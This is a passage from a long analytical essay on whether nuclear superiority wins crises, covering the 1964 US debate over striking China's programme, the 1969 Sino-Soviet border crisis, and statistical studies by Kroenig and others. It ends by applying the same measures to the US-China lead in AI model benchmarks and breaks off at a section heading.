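The discussion continued under Lyndon Johnson. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied military options that included American nuclear weapons, and the CIA planned covert action against the test site at Lop Nor. Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. Henry Rowen, who had worked with Kaysen on the plan for a small first strike in 1961, wrote a paper called *Doing Something About Communist China's Nuclear Program*.

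In September 1964 Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack alone. They again tried to interest the Soviet Union in joint action, without success. Johnson was also running for election as the candidate less likely to start a war.

The case for an attack was weak in any event. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had argued that bombing would only delay China's nuclear programme, and that a Chinese bomb would not be dangerous enough to justify the risk. Others in the government disagreed about the danger. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) finds that the State Department's intelligence bureau and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, forecast more accurately than the Pentagon office that gave the strongest warnings.

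American analysts also knew too little about the programme to guide an attack. They expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant they had not thought was ready. Bombing the suspected plutonium reactor might therefore not have stopped the test. The chance of removing the danger for good (*s* in the comparison of early and later wars) was low, as it had been with the Soviet Union after 1949.

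### China's force after five years

The Soviet Union had been at a similar stage in 1954, five years after its own first test. The warhead figures below are estimates, except those for the American stockpile.

| | Soviet Union in 1954 | China in 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 150 | 50 |
| Warheads held by the stronger rival | 1,703 (United States) | about 11,000 (Soviet Union) |
| Rival's advantage | 11 to 1 | about 220 to 1 |
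| Time from first test to a two-stage hydrogen bomb | 6 years 3 months (November 1955) | 2 years 8 months (June 1967) |
| Main carriers | Tu-4 bombers | Fewer than 10 DF-2 missiles and a handful of bombers |
| Within reach | Western Europe and Japan, but not the American mainland on a return flight | Parts of Siberia and the Soviet Far East, but not Moscow by missile |

China developed a hydrogen bomb faster than the Soviet Union had, but was slower to build weapons it could use. Its missiles used liquid fuel and were vulnerable to a first strike. In November 1968, Mao told a visiting Australian communist that China was "in a sense" still a non-nuclear power and would have to fight any war with conventional weapons. The CIA's estimate of Chinese missiles and bombers comes from Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), the most detailed study of the crisis.

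Outsiders could not be sure how many weapons China had ready. *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* (Burr 2000) reports that China began deploying the DF-2 missile in the autumn of 1966 and that American intelligence missed it. In 1968 the American commander in the Pacific did not expect China to have an operational nuclear force until 1969, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1968 CINCPAC China Assessment*. Soviet intelligence may have known more, since Soviet engineers had helped set up the programme in the 1950s, but those engineers had left in 1960.

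The two armies were closer to equal on the border itself. The Soviet Union had increased its divisions there from 14 in 1965 to about 30 in 1969, and since 1967 had backed them with mobile missiles with a 500-mile range and 500-kiloton warheads. China had about 59 divisions, but they were lightly armed and mostly on foot.

### From the ambush to the talks

On the night of 1 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers dug in on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that China and the Soviet Union both claimed. The next morning they ambushed a Soviet border patrol, killing 31 men by the Soviet count. Gerson argues that Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union, which had built up its forces on the border and had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous August. Soviet leaders saw the ambush as an unprovoked attack by a reckless government, and on 15 March their forces fought a much larger battle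 for the island, using tanks and about 10,000 artillery shells.

Soviet nuclear superiority did not prevent China's first attack. Gerson finds no sign that Chinese leaders considered the nuclear balance when they planned it. They expected a single small clash. After the second battle, Mao reportedly told his army to stop fighting.

Soviet leaders then combined offers of talks with threats. On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a revisionist and refused to connect him. The Soviet government proposed border talks on 29 March and again on 11 April. China answered the second proposal by asking the Soviets to "please calm down a little". Meanwhile, Soviet radio broadcasts in Mandarin told Chinese listeners that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads and that China had nothing to match them. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai,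 called this an empty show of strength.

On 24 May China said it was ready to negotiate, but only if the Soviet Union first admitted that the nineteenth-century treaties that fixed the border were "unequal". Soviet negotiators had refused to do this in 1964, fearing that it would weaken their legal claim if the talks failed.

Soviet pressure on China grew over the summer. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. On 13 August Soviet troops with tanks and helicopters killed between 28 and 38 Chinese soldiers at Tielieketi, on the border of Xinjiang, where China was especially weak. Soviet officials asked foreign communist parties how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department over lunch how the United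 States would react. Preble and Ruiz quote Davydov's claim that such a strike would remove the Chinese nuclear threat "for decades".

American officials were unsure what to make of this. The State Department's *The USSR and China* (1969), an intelligence estimate dated six days before the lunch, said that for the first time it was reasonable to ask whether a major war could break out. Secretary of State William Rogers put the chance of a strike at well under 50%, and his department called Davydov's question a curiosity. Kissinger thought the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that the Soviet Union had been sounding out other communist governments.

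China began to prepare for war at about the same time. The government planned to evacuate cities and ordered people to dig shelters. On 6 September Kosygin, who was in Hanoi for a funeral, asked the Vietnamese to pass on an offer to meet. Mao took four days to accept. Chinese leaders feared that Kosygin's aircraft would be full of commandos, so they put troops around Beijing airport before he met Zhou there on 11 September. Zhou told him that an attack on China's nuclear bases would mean war to the end.

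The two men agreed to hold border talks, but Chinese leaders became more frightened afterwards. They noticed that Kosygin had not explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike. On 16 September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist close to the KGB, wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet rockets were aimed at Chinese nuclear sites. China tested two nuclear devices later that month, but said little about them. Chinese leaders expected an attack on 1 October. When it did not come, they decided it would come with the Soviet negotiators, whose plane they thought might be carrying nuclear weapons.

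Mao and most of the leadership left Beijing. On 18 October Lin Biao, the defence minister, put China's nuclear missiles on alert for the only time in their history, without asking Mao first. His order covered a type of missile not yet in service. The Soviet delegation's plane landed without incident, and talks began on 20 October.

### Why China agreed to negotiate

Kroenig counts the crisis as a success for nuclear superiority, and Gerson calls it a rare case of nuclear compellence. China had ignored or rejected Soviet offers for months, then accepted one when its leaders came to fear a nuclear attack. It also dropped its demand that the Soviet Union call the old treaties unequal, a concession noted in a CIA report from that November, which Burr (2001) summarises in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*. The CIA's analysts thought this suggested that China had "flinched".

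Preble and Ruiz reply that China conceded nothing of substance. The talks lasted two decades, and an agreement in 1991 gave Zhenbao to China. Preble and Ruiz conclude that Soviet threats did not make China do anything it was not already inclined to do. This goes a little too far, because by October China had given up the condition it insisted on in May. But there is evidence that Chinese leaders were already moving towards talks. On 22 March, a week after the second battle, Mao had told Zhou to prepare for negotiations. Burr also describes a conversation that summer, before Davydov's lunch, in which Zhou seemed ready to accept a border along the deepest part of the river. Soviet negotiators had provisionally agreed to that line in 1964, so China was not offering to give up land it could reasonably have expected to keep.

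It is also unclear how much the nuclear threat mattered compared with the fighting on the border. Gerson thinks Helms's statement was the turning point because it convinced Chinese leaders that the Soviet soundings were serious, but the dates fit this poorly. One of the two main Chinese orders to prepare for war is dated 27 August, the day Helms spoke. Since Beijing was 12 hours ahead of Washington, the order was probably ready before the news arrived. A Chinese statement of 26 June had also already mentioned press reports of similar soundings. The clash at Tielieketi, two weeks before the order, explains it at least as well. The clash had surprised Mao, who until then had agreed with four of his marshals that a large war was unlikely.

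Tielieketi was a conventional defeat, and Chinese leaders feared a conventional invasion as well as a nuclear strike. They had seen Soviet troops seize Czechoslovakia a year earlier. In a letter to Kosygin on 18 September, Zhou proposed that both sides promise not to attack each other with their armed forces, "including nuclear forces", as part of a wider agreement to avoid fighting. Chinese leaders also had domestic reasons to encourage talk of war. In the mobilisation order of 28 August, they told rival factions of the Cultural Revolution to stop fighting one another and hand back their weapons.

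In Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (2019), a set of reviews of Kroenig's book, the political scientist Rachel Whitlark points out that China, the weaker side, started the crisis. She argues that it gave way because the Soviet threat had become believable, not because it had fewer weapons. Superiority and credibility are hard to separate completely, since a Soviet threat to destroy China's nuclear force would have been less believable if that force had been large and well hidden. But while the Soviet advantage may have been necessary for the threat to work, it wasn't enough, because it was much the same in March, when Zhou dismissed Soviet threats, as in September, when Mao agreed to a meeting.

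The Soviet Union, which had been attacked, got talks and an end to the serious fighting, but its threats also helped push China towards the United States. By late summer Chinese officials were hinting to Americans that they wanted better relations, often while expressing fear of a Soviet attack. Nixon and Kissinger were already looking for an opening to China, and Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972.

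### What held the Soviet Union back

Gerson finds no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear attack, although they probably had plans for one. The best-known account of a debate comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected. He said that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge bombs to end the Chinese threat for good. Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, objected that a few bombs would not destroy so large a country and that a massive attack would mean world war. Shevchenko is not a very reliable witness, since Burr notes that he sounded much more hawkish to an American diplomat in September 1969 than he later portrayed himself in his memoirs.

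China's few nuclear weapons could have helped deter a Soviet attack. Suppose that China had 15 missiles and bombers, and that a Soviet attack had a 95% chance of destroying each one. If those chances were independent, there was a 54% chance that at least one weapon would survive. To reduce that chance to 5%, the Soviet Union would have had to find every weapon and have a 99.7% chance of destroying each one. A surviving weapon might have failed to launch or missed its target, but a single hit could have destroyed much of Vladivostok or Khabarovsk. State Department analysts thought the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and counted this among the reasons against a strike.

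Soviet officers seem to have worried less about China's nuclear weapons than about its army. According to Gerson, most Soviet military specialists did not expect the weapons to survive a first strike. They feared that the army could cut the Trans-Siberian Railway and draw the Soviet Union into a guerrilla war with a country of 700 million people. Chinese leaders relied on that fear, and their public warnings threatened a long "people's war" rather than nuclear retaliation.

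The Soviet Union had been in a similar position in 1949, when its army's ability to overrun Western Europe was a better defence than its one or two bombs. Both countries had large armies near something the stronger side valued, which helped to protect them while their nuclear forces were small. A new nuclear state without such an army could not count on the same restraint, so neither case shows that a handful of bombs is enough to deter an attack.

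The United States had decided against a preventive war on the Soviet Union and against bombing China's nuclear programme. In 1969 the Soviet Union, though much stronger than China, did not attack the programme either. In all three cases an attack might have missed some of its targets, and it would probably have led to a wider war or only delayed the rival's programme. The Soviet decision is the least certain example of restraint, because Soviet leaders may have wanted only to frighten China into talks.

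The Soviet Union's best opportunity soon passed. According to the State Department's *China’s Strategic Attack Programs*, American intelligence estimated by 1974 that the Chinese force had about 130 missiles and bombers, and judged that China had a "modest but credible" ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union.

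## What studies of many crises show about superiority

The Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Soviet clash of 1969 and the American alert of 1973 each have several plausible explanations, and nobody can rerun them with a different nuclear balance. Political scientists have therefore compared many crises to see whether the side with the stronger arsenal wins more often. Their results conflict, partly because researchers define superiority and winning differently.

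### How a lead could help

Suppose a government in a crisis can either yield or stand firm. If it stands firm, war breaks out with probability *r*, and otherwise the rival gives way. Let *V* be what the government gains by winning rather than yielding, and *C* what war would cost it compared with yielding. On average it does better by standing firm as long as (1 − *r*)*V* is greater than *rC*, which means as long as

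*r* < *V* / (*V* + *C*).

This is the same rule as *V* / *C* in the Cuban case, where *C* stood for the whole loss from war and so already included *V*.

If *V* is 1 and *C* is 20, the government can accept a risk of about 5%. If a better arsenal halves *C* to 10, by destroying more of the enemy's weapons before launch, the government can accept about 9%. A rival whose *C* is still 20 should then give way first. But the acceptable risk depends only on the ratio of *C* to *V*, so a weaker country that expects twice the damage will accept the same risk if it values the prize twice as much.

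A larger arsenal helps in this way only if it lowers *C*. If war would ruin the country no matter how many weapons it had, adding more would not change the threshold.

### Kroenig's 52 pairings

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested this reasoning on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from the International Crisis Behavior project, an academic catalogue of crises around the world. He split the crises into 26 pairs of opponents and counted each pair twice, once from each side, giving 52 observations.

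Kroenig counts a side as superior if it had more warheads than its opponent, by any margin, and as a winner only if it achieved its basic goals, so compromises and stalemates are grouped with defeats. On these definitions, the superior side won roughly 14 of 26 cases (53%) and the inferior side won four (15%). Neither side won the rest. The link between superiority and winning held when Kroenig allowed for conventional forces, the stakes, and whether a state could retaliate after a first strike.

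The gap is large but rests on few crises. Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, counted by crisis instead of by pair and reported that at least one superior state achieved its goals in 11 of the 20 crises (55%), and at least one inferior state in four (20%). Fifteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 12% of the time. The comparison is crude, since a single crisis can fall into both groups, but it suggests that we can't rule out luck from the raw totals alone.

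### Sechser and Fuhrmann's threats

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) reported a very different result in the same issue of *International Organization*. Their study, which they defended in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, looked only at compellent threats backed by military force. Their data cover more than 200 such threats between 1918 and 2001, most of them made by states without nuclear weapons.

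They found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded, but that demands backed by a show of force during the crisis succeeded more often. They argue that nuclear weapons don't help because a country can't use them to seize territory intact, and because carrying out a nuclear threat would harm the country making it far more than winning most demands would benefit it. In the formula, *V* is usually too small to justify even a slight risk of war, and the target knows this.

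Kroenig (2013) opened an exchange on the blog *Duck of Minerva* by calling these results "bizarre". In 10 of the 29 relevant statistical models in the online appendix, nuclear weapons appeared to make a state's threats less successful, and stronger conventional forces appeared to do the same in seven models. He concluded that something was wrong with the data and that other researchers should not use them. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that researchers should judge data by how they were collected, not by whether the results are welcome.

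They are right about the principle, but a finding that strength is a handicap still needs an explanation. Strong states may often get their way without an explicit threat. Their explicit demands would then go mostly to opponents who have already decided to resist, and so would fail more often.

Another difference is that Kroenig compares nuclear-armed states with each other, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't. Kroenig includes every serious confrontation between nuclear powers, and in many of these the superior side only wanted to keep things as they were. Both results could therefore be correct if superiority helps a state keep what it has but not take more.

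Kroenig thinks the line between deterrence and compellence is too blurred to be useful. He points out that the Cuban missile crisis could count as either, depending on whether the status quo means the situation before the Soviet missiles arrived or after. He has a fair point about Cuba, but if defending something is generally easier than taking it, a study that mixes the two can attribute to superiority successes that came from defending.

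### Allies, bystanders and double counting

Sechser and Fuhrmann also objected that Kroenig's data entered each pair twice, which they compared to an exit poll that lists every voter once as having voted for one candidate and once as having voted against the other. Kroenig answered that both sides can win a crisis, or neither, so recording only one outcome would lose information. That justifies having two entries, but they aren't independent, and a researcher who treats them as independent will be too confident in the result.

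The results can depend heavily on how a crisis is divided into pairs of countries. Kroenig's source codes the Berlin crisis of 1961 as a Soviet victory, which counts against his theory because the United States had far more warheads. But the Soviet Union also had more warheads than Britain or France, so the same crisis yields two Soviet victories over weaker powers. Because each pair is entered twice, these become four observations that support the theory. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that Moscow is unlikely to have ignored the American arsenal when dealing with America's allies. When they combined the arsenals of allied countries, the effect of superiority disappeared.

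Kroenig's counterexample to counting an ally's nuclear weapons as a state's own is the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France attacked Egypt without telling the United States, and Eisenhower and Khrushchev both pressed them to withdraw. It would be absurd to credit Britain with the American arsenal in that crisis. But the three allies were on the same side over Berlin, so neither counting their arsenals together nor counting them separately suits every case. Kroenig says his main findings also hold when he leaves out states with a nuclear-armed protector.

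Some of the crises may not belong in the data. In 1964 the United States flew Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages from rebels whom the Soviet Union supported. Moscow denounced the operation. Kroenig's data list it as an American victory, although Washington had demanded nothing of Moscow and Moscow had conceded nothing. In the roundtable by Goldgeier and colleagues, the political scientist Charles Glaser would also drop Angola in 1975 and three other American-Soviet crises, because the chance of nuclear war was too small for anyone to take into account. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center thought the argument depended on a few key cases, and that the Congo and Angola were not among them.

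### The reanalysis by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev

In a draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reran Kroenig's analysis. They began with its *p*-value, the chance of finding a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if none existed. Researchers conventionally want a value below 0.05, and Kroenig's data gave 0.003.

An error in the data had grouped the 52 observations into 17 clusters instead of 26. Fixing this and applying a standard adjustment raised the *p*-value to 0.039. A stricter adjustment, designed for small numbers of clusters, raised it to 0.072, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. These changes came before any revision of the historical judgments.

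They then questioned several of those judgments. France had no usable nuclear weapons in 1961, and Israel probably had none during the Six-Day War of 1967. Estimates of the Indian and Pakistani arsenals overlapped so much that nobody could say which was larger in 1999 or 2001. Kroenig had also changed two outcomes from his source, recording a 1969 stalemate between the Soviet Union and China as a Soviet victory and a 1950 Soviet victory in Korea as a stalemate. Both changes helped his theory. Reversing them would change the success rates only slightly, to about 50% for superior states and 19% for inferior ones, but the sample is so small that even this affects the statistical test.

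To see how much these disputes mattered, the three built hundreds of versions of the data, choosing at random between Kroenig's coding and their own for each contested case. When they gave their full set of corrections even a 5% chance of being right, the effect of superiority was no longer significant at the more lenient 10% level. That result is less damaging than it sounds, because the *p*-value of 0.072 was already close to that limit. The result for the two reversals is more informative, since they needed about a 50% chance of being right to have the same effect.

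The side with more nuclear weapons also had stronger conventional forces in every crisis except Angola and Afghanistan. Because the two advantages almost always occurred together, statistical controls can't separate their effects, just as historians can't in the Cuban missile crisis. When Higgins and colleagues recorded conventional superiority as a yes or no, the *p*-value for nuclear superiority rose to 0.38.

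They did find that states with assured retaliation were more likely to win, a result that was significant at the 5% level in all but two versions of the analysis. They reason that a state whose weapons might not survive a first strike has more to fear from escalation and so gives way sooner. They call the finding tentative, but do not discuss the possibility that it partly reflects the general advantages of being a superpower. For much of the period, the states with assured retaliation were mainly the United States and the Soviet Union.

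The reanalysis undermines Kroenig's description of his evidence as "strong and unambiguous". But none of this proves that superiority is useless, because a study of 26 pairs of opponents could easily miss a real effect of moderate size.

### Larger leads, and who starts crises

If superiority works by lowering *C*, a big lead should help more than a small one. Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin tested this by trying every possible threshold for a large lead, from a single extra warhead to an arsenal many times the opponent's. Sukin summarised the results in the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023). When any lead counted, superiority was associated with winning, as Kroenig had found. When they looked only at crises in which one side had at least twice as many weapons, the advantage vanished, and at higher ratios it reversed. The weaker state deterred the stronger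 one 82% of the time when the ratio was at least 18 to 1, and the stronger state always failed when it was at least 50 to 1.

These percentages rest on very few crises. If the 82% is a simple proportion, it could come from as few as 11 cases. Going by warhead estimates for those years, the group above 50 to 1 would include the United States against the Soviet Union in Korea in 1950 and the Soviet Union against China in 1969. Scholars disagree about the outcomes of both crises. Fanlo and Sukin tried six ways of coding the outcomes, including one that followed Kroenig on these two crises, and found no advantage from large leads in any of them. We can reasonably conclude that a huge lead does not reliably win crises, but not that it causes a state to lose them.

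Their explanation is that much weaker states show more resolve, often because their survival is at stake. The formula allows another possibility. Suppose a stronger state has a *V* of 1 and a *C* of 10, while its rival has a *C* of 20. The rival can match the stronger state's tolerance for risk only in disputes where its own *V* is at least 2. If it stays out of all other disputes, the two sides will look evenly matched in the crises that occur, even though superiority has prevented many more.

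That argument implies that states should start fewer crises against opponents with superior arsenals. Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, tested this with new data on strategic forces and found that nuclear-armed states were no less likely to start a crisis with an opponent that had a superior arsenal. The result held across several measures of the nuclear balance.

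The data do not show that nuclear superiority deters other states from starting crises. This is a problem for the view that superiority matters, because a government can see roughly how the arsenals compare before it decides to start a crisis. The finding also fits the crises over Berlin in 1958 and 1961, Cuba in 1962 and Zhenbao in 1969, where the side with fewer weapons made the first move. But crises between nuclear powers are so rare that a modest deterrent effect could exist without showing up in the data.

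### When conventional threats work

In *Threading the Needle*, Tyler Bowen (2026) of the US Naval War College identified 13 demands that one nuclear power made of another while threatening a limited conventional defeat. Only five succeeded. In all five, the state making the demand had both a conventional operation that could work without growing into a wider war and nuclear forces strong enough to deter the other side from escalating.

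The best evidence comes from two crises between India and Pakistan. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India retook several of them without crossing the line, and Pakistan agreed to withdraw. In December 2001, after an attack on the Indian parliament, India mobilised more than 500,000 troops and demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 suspects and stop militants from entering Kashmir. This time India had no small operation likely to succeed. Pakistan did not hand over the suspects and only partly kept its promises about the militants.

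The nuclear balance was much the same in both crises, so it can't explain why India succeeded in one and mostly failed in the other. Kroenig treats India as superior in both, although Bowen cites an estimate of about eight warheads on each side in 1999. T. Negeen Pegahi, another reviewer in the roundtable by Goldgeier and colleagues, adds that a state emboldened by superiority would not have held back as India did at Kargil, where it forbade its aircraft to strike supply lines across the border.

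Bowen does leave a role for nuclear superiority. A state too weak to defend something with conventional forces can threaten to escalate, and an opponent that might lose most of its nuclear weapons to a first strike has reason to take the threat seriously. Bowen thinks this is why Khrushchev's demands over Berlin failed. Bowen argues that during the Cuban crisis, by contrast, Khrushchev's willingness to settle rose and fell with his expectation of an American invasion, not with the nuclear alert, which he had probably heard about by 25 October.

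The theory fits all 13 demands, but the fit is less convincing because Bowen already knew how each crisis had ended when deciding which operations counted as limited and effective. Bowen describes the planned attack on Cuba, an air strike followed by an invasion, as only "somewhat limited". Two of the demands also come from the war in Ukraine, which was still going on when the article appeared.

The studies are hard to combine because they can disagree about who won the same crisis. The Berlin crisis of 1961 is a Soviet victory in Kroenig's source and a Soviet failure in Bowen's article, while Sukin thinks it may have been a stalemate. More generally, Bell and Macdonald (2019) argue in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* that nuclear crises do not all follow the same logic, so the results are bound to change with the cases a researcher picks and how those cases are coded.

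### Which lead each study measures

| Study | What counts as a lead | What counts as success | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | More warheads in the stockpile | Achieving basic goals in a crisis | A lead helps |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | Having nuclear weapons at all | Getting a rival to meet a demand | No advantage |
| Higgins and colleagues | More warheads, and separately assured retaliation | Achieving basic goals in a crisis | Assured retaliation helps, and more warheads may not |
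| Fanlo and Sukin, in Carnegie Endowment | A stockpile several times larger | Achieving goals in a crisis | No advantage from twice as many upwards |
| Suh | Stronger strategic forces | Rival does not start a crisis | No effect found |
| Bowen | A usable conventional option plus strong retaliation | Getting a rival to meet a demand | Both are needed |

Only Sechser and Fuhrmann's study bears on monopoly, because many of the targets in their data had no nuclear weapons. Their result matches what happened from 1945 to 1949, when the United States won few concessions from Stalin through its monopoly on the bomb.

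Most of the other studies rely on stockpiles, which are easiest to count but a poor guide to how many weapons would survive a first strike and reach the rival's homeland. Fanlo and Sukin came closer to measuring this in an extra test that required a state to have three times as many weapons as its opponent and secure retaliatory forces of its own. Superiority of this kind did not reliably help either. Bowen comes closest by asking whether the opponent could destroy enough of a state's weapons to limit the damage, but the answers are one scholar's judgments about a handful of cases.

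Even a perfect count of surviving weapons would not show how leaders compare losses. In his 2018 book, Kroenig compares the number of people each side would lose. Pegahi imagines a war in which a country of one billion people would lose 34 million and a country of 100 million would lose 33 million. By Kroenig's method, the smaller country is superior, although it would lose 33% of its people and the larger one 3.4%.

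### Why states compete for a lead that may not help

Robert Jervis made the best-known case against the value of nuclear superiority in 1979. He argued that if each side can destroy the other's cities after suffering a first strike, having more weapons can't protect either of them. A leader would not "embark on a course of expansion while his cities were held hostage". The outcome of a crisis then depends on how much each side cares about the dispute and how much risk it will run. Scholars call this view the theory of the *nuclear revolution*.

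Jervis's argument applies when both countries have assured retaliation. Glaser, who largely agrees with him, accepts that superiority matters when one side can land only a few weapons, because ten nuclear explosions are far worse than one. But he expects a modern economy to collapse after dozens of explosions in major cities, and further explosions would add little. Glaser notes that the most serious American-Soviet crises, over Berlin and Cuba, came before both countries clearly had assured retaliation. There are therefore almost no serious American-Soviet crises that could support Kroenig's claim that superiority still matters once both sides have it. The main possible exception is the alert of 1973.

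Keir Lieber, Daryl Press and Brendan Green think Jervis took assured retaliation too much for granted, because a country can lose it. Green made the same argument with Austin Long in their work on tracking submarines and mobile missiles. They point to how governments behaved. Lieber and Press, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, write that "both superpowers were well aware of the benefits of nuclear primacy". If a few hundred well-hidden warheads were all anyone needed, it is hard to see why the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands and spent so much to find each other's submarines.

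This behaviour shows that governments wanted a lead, but not that they were right to want one. Armed services competing for budgets also had reasons to want more weapons. Still, the competition could make sense even if superiority never won a crisis, because a country that stops working on its submarines and missiles while its rival keeps improving may eventually lose the ability to retaliate. Jervis could then be right about how two countries with secure arsenals would bargain, and Lieber, Press and Green could also be right that keeping an arsenal secure takes constant effort.

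They would still disagree about whether a state can gain anything by threatening the other side's arsenal. The secret American study of 1963 estimated that striking first would reduce American deaths in a war from 93 million to 63 million. If *C* fell in the same proportion, from 20 to about 13.5, a president with a *V* of 1 could accept a 7% risk of war instead of 5%. But if a president fears the end of the United States as a functioning country, *C* might hardly fall, since either death toll could bring that about. Glaser doubts that history can show which is closer to how leaders think, because almost none of them has had to make the choice.

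## The American lead over China in AI, by the same measures

The United States has no monopoly on advanced AI. Chinese companies make models that would have been the best in the world some months earlier, and have enough chips to run many copies of them. The American lead is therefore more like the nuclear superiority of the 1950s and 1960s than the monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Its size again depends on whether one measures who has a capability first, who has more of it, or who uses it. The ability to retaliate has no agreed equivalent in AI.

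### How many months behind

The *frontier lag* is the time a follower takes to match the best capability the leader has already shown. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, measures it with an index that combines each model's scores on many standard tests (benchmarks) into one number. For every day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long ago the best American model was still no better than it. Epoch treats models within one point of each other as equal.

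In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was 145.3. The first American model to beat that by more than a point was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025 with a score of 146.8, so the lag was eight months. The lag averaged seven months over the three years to the end of 2025 and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. For comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic bomb.

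The measured lag depends on the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. In a later analysis, covering January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months if a model counted as caught up once its score was within the margin of error of the closed model's, and six months if its score had to be higher.

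The choice of tests matters more. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI used some tests that developers could not have seen, and the model did much worse on those. As an American agency, CAISI has an interest in the answer, but it chose its tests before it knew the results.

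### Why a small percentage can be many months

Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes that figure and also cites Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, whose own measure of the gap fell to about 3% by October. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg's earlier figures of 9% for May and 6% for June.

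These percentages are compatible with a lag of several months. If the leader's score rises by *g* points a month and the follower is *d* points behind, the lag is roughly

*d* / *g* months.

On Epoch's index, the American frontier rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.2 with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about one point a month. A 2.7% gap at that level is about four points, or four months of progress. Stanford used a different scale, so this is only an illustration, but three years of progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 raised the score on Epoch's index by only about 25%.

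A percentage also depends on where a scale starts. CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a rating of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 a rating of 800, which is 37% lower. Adding 10,000 to every rating would shrink that gap to 4% without changing the difference in ability. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful on CAISI's scale. The 460-point difference here means that GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times DeepSeek V4's odds of completing a given task.

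Easy tests also make the gap look smaller, because no model can score above 100%. These are some of CAISI's results for the same two models.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly secret | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, secret | 78% | 44% |
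| Computer security challenges | 71% | 32% |

An author could cite the mathematics to argue that China had caught up, or the security challenges to argue that it had not.

In late 2026 a change of tests widened the measured American lead within weeks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, revised its index at the end of October, adding harder tasks and more secret tests. 祁瑞峰 (Qi Ruifeng) (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, notes that one Kimi model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had ranked fourth in the world on the old version and ranked much lower on the new one. By early December the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese models scored 47, a gap of 28%, two months after Bloomberg reported a gap of 3%.

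*中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (虎嗅网 [Huxiu], 2026) compares this gap of 18 points with a gap of four points in January. Much of that increase probably comes from the change in tests. But the gap also grew on the new version alone, from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, because the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. This is better evidence than the January comparison that the American lead had widened, though one strong Chinese release could reverse the widening.

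A wider gap in points need not mean a longer lag. Qi cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the frontier moves twice as fast and China stays seven months behind, the gap in points doubles. Estimates of the lag differed even before the December scores. In October Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that it was two or three months. In late November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that it could reach nine months.

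| Period | Measured by | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 or 6 months |
| March 2026 | Stanford | Best Chinese and American models | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Best Chinese and American models | About 3% |
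| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Best Chinese and American models | 18 points, or 28% |

### Unreleased models and a short monopoly

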